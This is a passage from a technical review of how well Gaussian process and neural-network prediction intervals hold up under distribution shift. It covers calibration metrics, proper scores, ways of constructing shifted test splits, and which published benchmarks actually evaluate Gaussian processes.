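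Some cruder approximations avoid the problem in neural networks. A fully connected network classified 43% of digits with added noise correctly with accurate sampling, 63% with a variational approximation that treats all weights as independent, and 71% with conventional training. The variational approximation generally cannot represent an undetermined combination of several weights, though it can reproduce the prior for the weights attached to a single pixel that is always black. Deep ensembles average conventionally trained networks, in which the undetermined combinations are close to zero.

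Izmailov and colleagues also proposed a prior that gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. The weights can then vary little in directions where the inputs do not vary. This prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 33% to 58%. It helped little with changes in brightness or fog, for which they designed another prior.

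These results date from 2021 and come mostly from small networks, because accurate sampling took so much computation. More recent models, such as the sampled GP of Zheng and colleagues, avoid this mechanism by keeping the network fixed and sampling only the function on top of it, so they ignore uncertainty about the features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* similarly criticizes SNGP for not representing disagreement between the solutions that training could have found.

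### Separating approximation error from a wrong prior

If an approximate GP's intervals fail on the target, the cause may be the approximation or the prior, and a more accurate approximation fixes only the first. A modeller can tell which is at fault by comparing the approximation with an exact GP on a random subset of the source that is small enough for the exact GP. With 5,000 measurements, the kernel matrix takes only 0.2 GB.

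1. Fit the exact GP and the approximation to this subset with the same kernel, parameters and noise variance.
2. Compare their means and variances at the target inputs. A clear difference is approximation error, and more inducing points or random features should reduce it.
3. If they agree but the intervals still miss labelled target outcomes too often, look for the fault in the kernel, the parameters, the noise model or a change in $p(y\mid x)$.
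4. Refit the approximation to increasingly large subsets, because variance starvation may appear only with more data. If the variance far from the data keeps falling, compare it with the lower limit $\sigma_f^2-|\mathbf{k}_*|^2/\sigma_n^2$.

For a deep kernel, this comparison tests only the GP layer, since both versions use the same features. The modeller should also measure how far each target input lies from its nearest training input in feature space, and do the same for held-out source inputs. If clearly unfamiliar target inputs lie no further away than the held-out ones, the network has removed the difference, and no GP fitted to its features can widen the intervals.

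A more accurate kernel approximation can slightly worsen calibration. When Zheng and colleagues increased the number of columns in $L$ from 100 to 500 on a subset of PCam, the error in the kernel matrix fell from 14.2% to 6.7%, but the calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.053. They chose 200 columns, which gave the best log likelihood. The number of columns is part of the model, and a value that happens to offset a poor prior on source data may not do so on target data.

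## Choosing calibration metrics and reading them together

To judge whether a GP's intervals fail on labelled target data, a modeller has to choose a metric, and the common metrics can disagree about the same predictions. Suppose there are $m$ labelled test points. For point $i$, the model gives a mean $\mu_i$, a predictive standard deviation $s_i$ and a 95% interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and the measured outcome is $y_i$. The standardised error

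$$z_i = \frac{y_i-\mu_i}{s_i}$$

is the prediction error in units of its stated standard deviation.

### Coverage, width and sampling error

Coverage and width are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}[l_i\le y_i\le u_i], \qquad \text{width} = \frac{1}{mR}\sum_{i=1}^m (u_i-l_i),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lawal and colleagues take $R$ to be the range of outputs over source and target together. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, instead measure width in standard deviations of the training outputs, so widths from the two papers are not comparable.

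Kompa and colleagues would like coverage to stay high and interval width to grow as data become less familiar. Neither metric shows where the misses are or how large they are. An outcome just outside its interval lowers coverage as much as one ten widths away.

Coverage measured on a finite test set also has sampling error. If the $m$ test points are independent and the true coverage is $c$, the standard error is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$, which is about 0.022 for $c=0.95$ and $m=100$. A model with exactly 95% coverage then scores between 0.91 and 0.99 about 97% of the time, so a result of 0.92 is only weak evidence of a problem. Halving the standard error takes four times as many points.

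Test points are often correlated, either because their inputs are close together or because they come from the same machine or batch, so each extra point adds less information. When the hits and misses at every pair of points have correlation $\rho$, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$, 100 points give a standard error of 0.072, about the same as nine independent points would. Adding more points of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.069. For data from several engines, a modeller can get a more realistic standard error by resampling whole engines instead of single rows. The test engines should also be absent from the training data, because Lawal and colleagues found that rows from an engine in the training data are easier to predict than rows from a new one.

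Worst-subgroup coverage divides the test points into groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$ and takes the lowest coverage among them,

$$\min_g \frac{1}{|G_g|}\sum_{i\in G_g}\mathbb{1}[l_i\le y_i\le u_i].$$

The worst group's coverage can be low by chance as well as because of a real failure. If a model has 95% true coverage in each of five groups of 20 independent points, the lowest observed coverage is still 90% or less about 78% of the time, and 85% or less about a third of the time. The result also depends on the group boundaries. Lawal and colleagues recompute their bands for each test set, so the worst band on the source and the worst band on the target can cover different ranges of inputs.

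### Calibration curves and the probability integral transform

Coverage at 95% tests a single level. The probability integral transform (PIT) tests all levels at once by converting each outcome into the probability that the model gave to values at or below it. For a Gaussian prediction this is

$$U_i = \Phi(z_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the predictions are calibrated, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. Pion and Vazquez explain how to read their histogram: a U shape means that the intervals are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A pile at one end means that the predicted means are too low or too high, as happens when a GP returns to its prior mean while the true function keeps rising.

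The calibration curve plots the share of PIT values at or below $q$, written $\hat p(q)$, against $q$. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and the miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal,

$$\int_0^1 |\hat p(q)-q|\,dq.$$

Many studies, including that of van der Lende and colleagues, instead compare the stated and observed coverage of central intervals, which ignores the direction of errors. If a model underestimates every target outcome, and the standardised errors are distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, all central intervals still have exactly the right coverage. The PIT histogram would show the bias, because all the PIT values would lie above 0.5.

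Both versions average over the test inputs, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a simulation with a wide range of stated uncertainties. The simulated errors were 25% too large for the smaller half of the uncertainties and 20% too small for the larger half. Each half had a miscalibration area of 0.07, but the area for the whole set was close to zero.

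A model that is calibrated on average on the source may not be calibrated on the target, as the example of young and old concrete showed. Pion and Vazquez construct a more extreme case, in which a model is perfectly calibrated on average but plainly wrong. The true function is a constant, and the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. At input $x$, the model predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean $\Phi^{-1}(x)$ above the constant, so its predictions are far too low near 0 and far too high near 1. The PIT value at $x$ is $1-x$, so the PIT values are uniform on the source. The 95% interval contains the constant exactly when $x$ is between 0.025 and 0.975, so coverage on the source is 95%. Coverage falls to 50% on a target with inputs uniform between 0.95 and 1, and rises to 100% on a target with inputs uniform between 0.1 and 0.9.

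### Standardised errors

The mean squared standardised error is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i^2.$$

The mean square of the standardized errors $z_i$ should be close to 1, whether or not the errors are Gaussian. A value of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as stated. Rasmussen and colleagues use a related test from Pernot, which checks whether a 95% confidence interval for the variance of the $z_i$ contains 1. Under shift, the mean square is safer because the variance subtracts the average error and so ignores a constant bias.

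A few extreme errors can dominate this metric, and opposite errors can cancel here too. If half the errors are 25% too large and half are 20% too small, the mean squared standardised error is 1.10, which looks almost right. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, avoid much of this cancellation by sorting the test points into $B$ bins by their stated standard deviation. In each bin they compare the root-mean-square error, $\text{RMSE}_b$, with the root of the mean stated variance, $\text{RMV}_b$. The average relative gap is the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE),

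$$\text{ENCE} = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B \frac{|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}.$$

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the same name for a version that squares both quantities. If every error is twice as large as stated, the original formula gives 1 and the squared one gives 3, so readers need to check the definition before comparing values.

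A stationary GP gives nearly the same standard deviation to every prediction far from the training data. Binning by stated uncertainty therefore can't separate inputs just past the distance where the standard deviation levels off from inputs much further away, but binning by distance from the training data can.

A GP also states how its errors should be correlated, which allows a joint test. Let $V$ be the predictive covariance matrix of all $m$ outcomes, including noise. Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

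$$D^2 = (\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top V^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

If the model is right, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, so its mean is $m$. When the model expects strongly correlated errors at neighbouring points, fifty neighbouring outcomes that are all somewhat too high count more like one error than fifty in $D^2$.

Ngom drew a function from a GP with a Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ and fitted a GP with a squared exponential kernel to noisy samples of it. The predicted mean stayed close to most of the 80 test points, but $D^2$ was 129, and a correct model would produce a value at least that high with probability 0.0004. Because errors that are too large and too small can cancel in $D^2$, Ngom also transformed the errors into independent components and checked whether their PIT values were uniform. Too many of those values were close to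 0. A model can fail a joint test because only its correlations between errors are wrong, so a failure does not prove that the individual intervals are wrong.

### Proper scores

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Proper scores therefore give forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hide their uncertainty. For Gaussian predictions, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

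$$\text{NLL} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left(\tfrac12\log(2\pi s_i^2)+\tfrac12 z_i^2\right).$$

As *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability density at the actual outcome. Its squared term makes it very sensitive to overconfidence, since one outcome ten standard deviations from the predicted mean adds 50 to the sum. The NLL also depends on the units, so the same model of concrete strength has an NLL 1.93 higher in megapascals than in ksi.

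Rasmussen and colleagues point out that an accurate model can have a lower NLL than a less accurate one even if its uncertainties are random. They therefore compare the NLL with what it would be if the errors came from the stated distributions. For Gaussian predictions, the expected gap can be calculated without simulation as half the mean squared standardised error, minus one half. The comparison therefore adds only an estimate of the sampling error to that simpler metric.

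The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predictive distribution function $F_i$ with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome,

$$\text{CRPS}_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F_i(t)-\mathbb{1}[t\ge y_i]\big)^2dt.$$

For a Gaussian prediction it equals

$$s_i\left[z_i\big(2\Phi(z_i)-1\big)+2\phi(z_i)-\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Lower is better, and the unit is that of the output. If an outcome lies far outside its interval, the CRPS is close to $|y_i-\mu_i|-0.56\,s_i$, so it mostly measures the point error. In extrapolation, a model with a better mean can have a better CRPS than one with much more honest intervals.

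The Winkler score, also called the interval score, evaluates only the interval. At the 95% level, $\alpha=0.05$ and the score for one point is

$$(u_i-l_i)+\frac2\alpha(l_i-y_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i<l_i]+\frac2\alpha(y_i-u_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i>u_i].$$

The interval score penalizes an observation outside the interval by 40 times its distance from the nearest bound. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) notes that the CRPS combines performance at all quantiles, while the interval score uses only two, here 2.5% and 97.5%.

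Consider ten test points and two models. The first model's intervals have width 1 and miss two outcomes by 0.2 each, so its average score is

$$1+\frac{40\times 0.4}{10}=2.6.$$

The second model's intervals have width 4 and contain all ten outcomes, so it scores 4. The model with 80% coverage scores better because its misses are small and the second model's intervals are much wider than these outcomes require. The order would reverse if the two misses were larger than 0.375 each.

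The better score does not make the first model's intervals reliable. Extending them by 0.2 on each side would include all ten outcomes and improve the score to 1.4. A proper score ranks models by a combination of accuracy, width and misses, so coverage is needed to check whether the intervals contain the stated 95% of outcomes. Lawal and colleagues also warn about methods that rank well on the Winkler score because their intervals are narrow.

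Metrics differ greatly in how strongly they respond to the same fault. The table shows expected values for Gaussian predictions when the real errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Fault | Coverage | Interval width | Mean squared standardised error | NLL | CRPS | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 4.7 |
| Stated standard deviation is 0.5 | 67% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.23 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
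| Stated standard deviation is 2 | 99.99% | 7.8 | 0.25 | 1.74 | 0.66 | 7.8 |
| Predicted mean is 2 too low | 48% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 3.42 | 1.54 | 20.7 |

Halving the stated standard deviations lowers coverage by 28 percentage points and nearly doubles the Winkler score, but worsens the CRPS by only 8%. Intervals that are too narrow and means that are too low both reduce coverage, but only the low means greatly increase the CRPS.

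Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, found such disagreements in practice. They trained ensembles of neural networks on 16 real datasets and ranked the datasets by each metric. The proper scores ranked the datasets similarly, but partly in the reverse order of the metrics that compare stated with observed frequencies. Some disagreement is expected because a proper score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. A worse score on the target than on the source therefore does not by itself show that the intervals have become less reliable. Proper scores are most useful for comparing models on the same target points.

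In another experiment, Wibbeke and colleagues reduced all stated standard deviations by 10% and counted only metric changes of at least 3%. Most proper scores changed by less than that. This is unsurprising for the CRPS, which is expected to rise by only 0.3% when errors are Gaussian. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion, which multiplies interval width by a penalty if coverage is below 95%. With their suggested settings, that penalty jumps from 1 to 2.6 when coverage on 100 points falls from 95% to 94%, a difference well within sampling error.

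### Wrong scale and wrong ranking

Two models can have similar coverage even if a modeller could repair only one of them. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 at half the target inputs and 3 at the other half.

Model A predicts standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. It ranks the two groups correctly but halves the true standard deviation in each, so its 95% intervals cover only 67% of either group. Doubling their width restores 95% coverage in both. Model B predicts a standard deviation of 1 for every input, which gives 95% coverage in the first group and 49% in the second, or 72% on average. Widening its intervals by a factor of 2.5 raises average coverage to 95%, but coverage is then 100% in the first group and 90% in the second, so the average falls again if the target distribution shifts towards the second group. Model B's widened intervals also have an average width of 9.9,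 compared with 7.8 for Model A's doubled intervals.

The usual measure of ranking is Spearman's correlation between interval width and absolute error,

$$\rho_S = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(u_i-l_i),\ \text{rank}(|y_i-\mu_i|)\big).$$

Multiplying all interval widths by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged, so the ranking contains no information about scale. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* notes that the ranking may be enough for choosing which measurement to make next. Safety-critical uses may depend more on calibration.

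A calibration curve does not detect whether a model ranks its predictions wrongly by uncertainty. Levi and colleagues prove this with standard normal outcomes and predictions whose widths are random and unrelated to the errors. With a suitable distribution of widths, the calibration curve is exactly diagonal. Their ENCE would detect this mismatch, but it can be zero for a model that gives every prediction the same uncertainty, if that uncertainty is correct on average. They therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary.

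Even perfect uncertainties have a rank correlation well below 1 with the size of the errors, because a prediction with a wide interval can happen to be accurate. In simulations by Rasmussen and colleagues, correct uncertainties had a correlation of 0.55 when the standard deviations covered a wide range and 0.31 when the largest was only three times the smallest. They suggest drawing errors from the model's own predictive distributions about 1,000 times and comparing the observed correlation with the simulated ones. This comparison is particularly useful when a GP extrapolates, because if all the intervals have reached their maximum width, the correlation is close to zero or undefined even if the prior is right.

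Correcting the scale of the predicted uncertainties requires labelled outcomes from the target. For Gaussian predictions, the single scaling factor for the standard deviations that minimises the NLL is the root mean square of the standardised errors. A factor fitted to source data may not suit the target, and the ranking of the uncertainties may not carry over either. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* warns that the ENCE and rank correlation measured on familiar molecules do not show whether the uncertainties are correct in extrapolation.

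### A minimum report

A reader can judge a model's intervals under shift from five results, each given for held-out source points and for target points:

1. **Coverage** at the stated level, with its standard error and the number of independent units, such as engines or batches of concrete.
2. **Width**, with the quantity used to normalise it. If coverage falls and width has barely changed, the model did not respond to the shift. If coverage is close to 100% and the intervals are wider than the range of outputs, they are correct but useless.
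3. **A proper score**, computed on the same points for every model. The Winkler score suits users who rely on intervals, especially if the modeller reports the width and the penalties for misses on each side separately. The NLL or CRPS suits users who need the whole distribution.
4. **Point error**, for instance the root-mean-square error divided by $R$. A small point error does not validate the uncertainty, as Ngom stresses, but it helps to show whether coverage fell because the errors grew or because the intervals narrowed.
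5. **Coverage by distance from the training data**, in bands fixed before looking at the outcomes, with the number of points in each. For a stationary GP with a separate length-scale $\ell_j$ for each input, a natural distance is

$$d(x_*) = \min_i\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(x_{*j}-x_{ij})^2}{\ell_j^2}},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is input $j$ of training point $i$. This expresses distance in length-scales, so the modeller can see whether misses begin while the variance is still growing or only after it has levelled off. Models with different kernels need a shared distance, such as one based on standardised inputs, because otherwise each model would sort the same test points into different bands.

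## Choosing or building a shifted test set

Calibration metrics need labelled outcomes from the target distribution, which modellers usually lack when deciding whether to deploy a model. They commonly split existing data instead, so that the training and test sets differ in a known way. The split determines which of a GP's assumptions the test can check.

### Random splits and biased sampling

A random split assigns rows to the training and test sets by chance, so it contains no shift. It is still worth running as a baseline, because it can show whether the intervals are miscalibrated even without shift.

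Biased sampling makes some inputs rarer in the source without removing them. The milder concrete split of Lawal and colleagues is an example. Each row joins the source with probability

$$\pi(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k z(v)}},$$

where $v$ is the variable along which the data shift, such as the logarithm of a concrete's age, $z(v)$ is its standardised value, and $k=1.5$. The remaining rows form the target. A row with an average $v$ has an even chance of joining the source. One standard deviation above the average, the chance is 18%, and at two it is 5%. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio is

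$$\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)} \propto \frac{1-\pi(v)}{\pi(v)} = e^{k z(v)}.$$

The modeller therefore knows the ratio exactly, up to a constant. If $v$ is one of the recorded inputs, selection cannot change $p(y\mid x)$, so the result is a pure covariate shift. Setting $k$ to 0 gives a random split, and larger values give a more severe shift.

A known ratio also lets the modeller predict coverage on the target from held-out source points. If point $i$ has weight $w_i=e^{kz(v_i)}$, the weighted share of points whose intervals contain the observed value is $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[l_i\le y_i\le u_i]/\sum_i w_i$. Apart from sampling error, this should equal the coverage on the target, because covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs.

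Biased sampling tests a GP where source data are sparse. It provides little evidence of how the GP behaves where the variance has returned to its prior value, because most target points still have some source data nearby.

### Gaps and tails

A gap split removes a middle range of one input from the source. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) sorted each of nine UCI regression datasets by one input, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. They repeated this for every input, so a dataset with eight inputs gives eight splits.

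Their purpose was to expose a fault in Bayesian neural networks whose approximate posterior treats all weights as independent. Suppose such a network has one hidden layer with fixed input weights. If $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $W_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[W_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each term is a convex function of $x$, so the network's variance inside a gap can't exceed the larger of its values at the two edges. A GP doesn't have this restriction, and Foong and colleagues used one in a one-dimensional example to show that the approximation was at fault.

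On the naval dataset, which concerns the condition of a ship's gas turbine, one of these networks had an average log likelihood of 6.0 on random splits and −1,962 on gap splits. With a different approximation, which treats the network as linear in its weights around the best fit, the average fell only from 6.4 to −16. On the concrete dataset, both models scored about −3.1 on random splits and −3.5 on gap splits. Only the naval dataset and one on the energy use of buildings clearly separated the two approximations, so testing on a few gap splits can easily miss a serious fault.

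A gap can be uninformative if the chosen input hardly affects the output. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore cuts gaps only along inputs that correlate strongly with the output, such as cement and superplasticizer for concrete. A GP with a separate length-scale for each input usually learns a very long length-scale for an irrelevant input. Removing the middle third of the data along that input then barely changes the predictive variance, so good coverage in the gap is only weak evidence of calibration under shift.

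A gap is also easier for a GP than a tail, because data on both sides constrain the function. With a squared exponential kernel, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior standard deviation is 0.80 at one length-scale beyond a single measurement. It is 0.60 in the middle of a gap two length-scales wide with one measurement at each edge, although the nearest measurement is equally far away.

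A held-out-tail split puts every point above a threshold in the target set, as in the split of the concrete data at 28 days. Lawal and colleagues also train on the coolest 75% of a power plant's hours and test on the hottest 25%, and train on yacht hulls at low speeds and test at higher speeds. These splits mainly test a GP's prior mean, signal variance and kernel family.

The threshold that separates source from target should apply to an input. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) instead splits some of its datasets by output. In one, a model that counts cells in synthetic microscope images is trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. This works if the image determines the count, because selecting by count is then a way of selecting images. It does not work when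 the output is noisy. If a modeller removes every concrete specimen stronger than 50 MPa from the source, mixes with an expected strength of exactly 50 MPa keep only their weaker specimens. Their average strength in the source is then too low by 0.8 noise standard deviations, so $p(y\mid x)$ differs between source and target.

### Noise added to the inputs

Another approach keeps the source unchanged and alters the test inputs. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise with covariance $5I$ to the test inputs of six UCI datasets "to induce distribution shifts", and compared the predictions with the original outcomes. On the concrete dataset, the mean absolute errors of the four neural-network methods they tested ranged from 44 to 76 MPa. Without the noise, their own method had a validation error of 4.3 to 4.6 MPa,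 depending on one setting.

This is not a pure covariate shift. Suppose a mix with 300 kg of cement per cubic metre reaches 40 MPa, and the noise changes the recorded cement to 500 kg but leaves the recorded strength at 40 MPa. A model that correctly predicts the strength of a 500 kg mix then gets a large error, because its prediction is compared with the strength of the 300 kg mix.

A simple case shows how much the relation changes. Let the true input $x$ have a standard normal distribution, and let the outcome be $x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. The test records $x'=x+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has variance $s^2$. Given the recorded input, the outcome then has the distribution

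$$y\mid x' \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\frac{x'}{1+s^2},\ \ \sigma_n^2+\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right).$$

With $s^2=5$ and $\sigma_n=0.3$, the slope falls from 1 to 0.17 and the standard deviation of the outcome rises from 0.3 to 0.96. A model that has learned the original relation perfectly predicts $x'\pm0.59$. These intervals would contain 95% of the outcomes for new specimens whose inputs really were $x'$, but they contain only 21% of the old outcomes. The recorded inputs are the same in both cases, so no model could use them to determine which interval is right.

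The same test can make a stationary GP look better calibrated than it is. Heavy noise moves most test inputs far from the training data, where the GP predicts its prior mean with its widest interval. The old outcomes still follow the source distribution. If the prior mean is close to their average and the signal and noise variances sum to roughly their variance, the interval will contain about 95% of them. The GP would then pass even if its intervals missed a real trend beyond the data, as they did with the squared exponential kernel in the rising-line example.

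Adding noise to the inputs is a reasonable test if the deployed system will have worse sensors, because the outcome then does depend on the true input while the model receives a distorted one. But the modeller should report this as a conditional shift and choose the noise level from the sensor's specifications. The same objection applies to most of the corruptions that van der Lende and colleagues used on protein data.

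Corrupted photographs are a more defensible case of covariate shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) use the term for rotating and shifting handwritten digits and for applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur, to photographs at five intensities. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so one rule for assigning labels can cover both the original and the altered images. The same reasoning does not justify keeping the recorded strength of a concrete mix after changing its recipe, because the new recipe can change the strength. Even for images, the argument weakens as the alteration grows. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6.

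### Sites, periods and families

Natural shifts come from differences that already exist in the data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with such shifts, includes PovertyMap, in which a model estimates a region's wealth from satellite images. Training and test images come from different countries, because many countries have satellite images but no household surveys. *Shifts* (2021) includes a tabular weather dataset that drifts over time, in which a model predicts air temperature from station measurements and weather forecasts.

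*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) argues that WILDS suits application-oriented evaluation better than datasets made by deleting or corrupting data. Some results of Gustafsson and colleagues support this, because their method nearly restored the intended coverage under an artificial shift but barely improved it under a realistic one. They let a neural network decline to predict when its internal features for an image differed from those for the training images. On synthetic cell images, the network made predictions for about half of the images, and coverage of its nominal 90% intervals rose from 54% to 89%. On ultrasound images of hearts, it declined 29% of the images, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

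The disadvantage of natural shifts is that they often change $p(y\mid x)$ too. WILDS mentions economic and cultural differences between countries, so villages that look similar may differ in wealth if they are in different countries. Low coverage in such a test shows that the model is unsafe to use there, but not whether the GP's variance was too small for unfamiliar inputs or $p(y\mid x)$ had changed.

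A related approach holds out whole families of similar items. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds 1,375 such tasks, called MatUQ, from six materials datasets. Some tasks hold out a cluster of crystals with similar structures, and others hold out materials from sparsely populated regions of structure or property space. The tasks based on property values select on the output, so they have the problem described above for noisy outcomes.

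Coverage estimates are imprecise when families are small. One of the six datasets has 636 materials, so dividing it into 50 clusters leaves about 13 in each. With 13 independent points and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error of the observed coverage is 6 percentage points. A modeller would have to pool the tasks to estimate coverage precisely enough to be useful.

### Building a test for a particular model

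A modeller with a specific use in mind can usually build a more relevant test than any public benchmark. The following procedure draws largely on Lawal and colleagues.

1. **Name the deployment variable.** This is the quantity that will differ most between training and use, such as age, temperature, speed or calendar time. If the purpose is to test covariate shift, it should be one of the model's inputs or a function of them.

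2. **Split along that variable.** Use biased sampling if the deployed model will see rare but familiar inputs, and a held-out tail if it will see entirely new ones. Set aside a random part of the source as a second test set, so that coverage before and after the shift comes from the same trained model. Lawal and colleagues reserve 30%.

3. **Grade the severity.** A single hard split shows that the intervals fail but not where they begin to fail. Gustafsson and colleagues built two sequences of five datasets, each starting without a shift, and coverage fell step by step. A cheaper option is to train one model and score it on successive bands of the target, each further from the source. This also keeps the amount of training data the same at every step.

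4. **Keep repeated measurements of one unit together.** Lawal and colleagues assign whole engines to either training or test, and Gustafsson and colleagues assign whole brain scans instead of individual slices. The exception is when the deployed model will have earlier measurements of the same unit. To predict the one-year strength of concrete from early tests, the source should include young specimens of the mixes in the target.

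5. **Tune on source data only.** This applies to the kernel, the parameters and even the mean and standard deviation used to scale the inputs. Lawal and colleagues divide the training rows again, 80% to 20%, and choose settings by the Winkler score on the smaller part. Choosing the split by its results also uses target outcomes. For most of their datasets, Tan and colleagues set the number of clusters in one type of split to maximise prediction error. That makes a demanding stress test, but its average error overstates what an ordinary new family would cause.

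6. **Check that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged.** Splitting on a recorded input guarantees this within one dataset. Splitting on anything else does not, even if the inputs look similar. In the air-quality data of Lawal and colleagues, at most 1.6% of winter readings lie outside the earlier range of any single input, but cold weather and ageing sensors change what a given reading means. Where source and target overlap, fit one GP to each and compare their means at shared inputs. Differences well beyond their combined uncertainty suggest a conditional shift. Where they do not overlap, only knowledge of the process can support the assumption.

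Another useful check is whether the shift affects point predictions. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) keeps only tasks on which well-tuned models lose a statistically significant amount of accuracy. This filter is too strict for a study of intervals, because a shift can make a GP's intervals much too wide without changing accuracy.

### Which benchmarks include a Gaussian process

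The study by Kompa and colleagues is the most likely to mislead a reader about GPs. They list GPs among their methods and describe tests "with and without dataset shift", but they ran the GPs only on the tests without shift.

Those tests used nine regression datasets with ordinary public splits. They compared five neural-network methods with two baselines, linear regression and a GP with a squared exponential kernel. Averaged over the nine datasets, the GP's 95% intervals covered more than 95% of outcomes. Two variational neural networks, one with uncertain weights in every layer and one with uncertain weights only in the last, also averaged more than 95% coverage, with narrower average intervals than the GP's.

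The intervals from ensembles and from dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, covered far fewer outcomes. They spanned the middle 95% of repeated predictions, 40 for the ensemble and 200 for dropout. Such intervals reflect disagreement between predictions but not measurement noise, and this omission probably explains part of the shortfall.

The shifted tests used image classification. Kompa and colleagues took Ovadia and colleagues' predictions for altered digits and photographs and, for each image, formed the smallest set of classes whose probabilities added up to 95%. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the sets from all seven models contained the right digit at least 95% of the time. Coverage then fell as rotation increased, but recovered somewhat beyond about 120 degrees, probably because digits such as 0 and 8 look the same upside down. On corrupted photographs from the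 large image collection ImageNet, no method's sets grew enough to maintain coverage. None of these models was a GP, so the high coverage of GPs in the regression tests is not evidence of their coverage under shift.

Ovadia and colleagues tried scalable GPs, found them hard to train on 37 million advertising records and on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and reported no GP results. Among the neural networks they tested, good calibration on ordinary validation data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using validation data, worked well for mild corruption but much less well for severe corruption. Ensembles did best under stronger shifts, and ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit.

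Gustafsson and colleagues tested regression prediction intervals on eight image datasets and four variants. They first adjusted every method to cover exactly 90% of validation outcomes, so any later loss of coverage must come from the difference between validation and test data. Coverage stayed near 90% without a shift. With a shift, it fell to 82–89% on the satellite images from PovertyMap, 60–80% on the heart images, and mostly 55–70% on tissue images from a different hospital.

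On the cell images with 1 to 200 cells, an ensemble's intervals covered 59% of the true counts. That figure combines familiar images, with 50 to 150 cells, and unfamiliar ones. If the counts are spread evenly and the intervals still cover 90% in the familiar range, coverage outside that range is only about 27%. The study reports interval widths only for the validation data, so readers can't tell how much the intervals widened on the shifted images. None of its ten methods is a GP, and the one it calls "Gaussian" is a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance.

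MatUQ does not include a GP either. Tan and colleagues trained twelve neural networks that represent each crystal as a graph of atoms. They judged the networks' uncertainties by their correlation with the errors, which does not test whether the uncertainties are too large or too small.

| Benchmark | Data | Kind of shift | GP included? | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foong and colleagues | Nine UCI regression datasets | Gap in one input | Only in a one-dimensional illustration | Log likelihood |
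| Ovadia and colleagues | Classification of images, text and advertising records | Corruptions, rotations and unrelated data | No | Accuracy, NLL, Brier score, calibration error |
| Kompa and colleagues, regression | Nine regression datasets | None | Yes | Coverage, width |
| Kompa and colleagues, classification | Digits and photographs | Rotations, translations and corruptions | No | Coverage, size of the prediction set |
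| Gustafsson and colleagues | Eight image-regression datasets | Output ranges, countries, hospitals | No | Coverage on the target, width on validation data |
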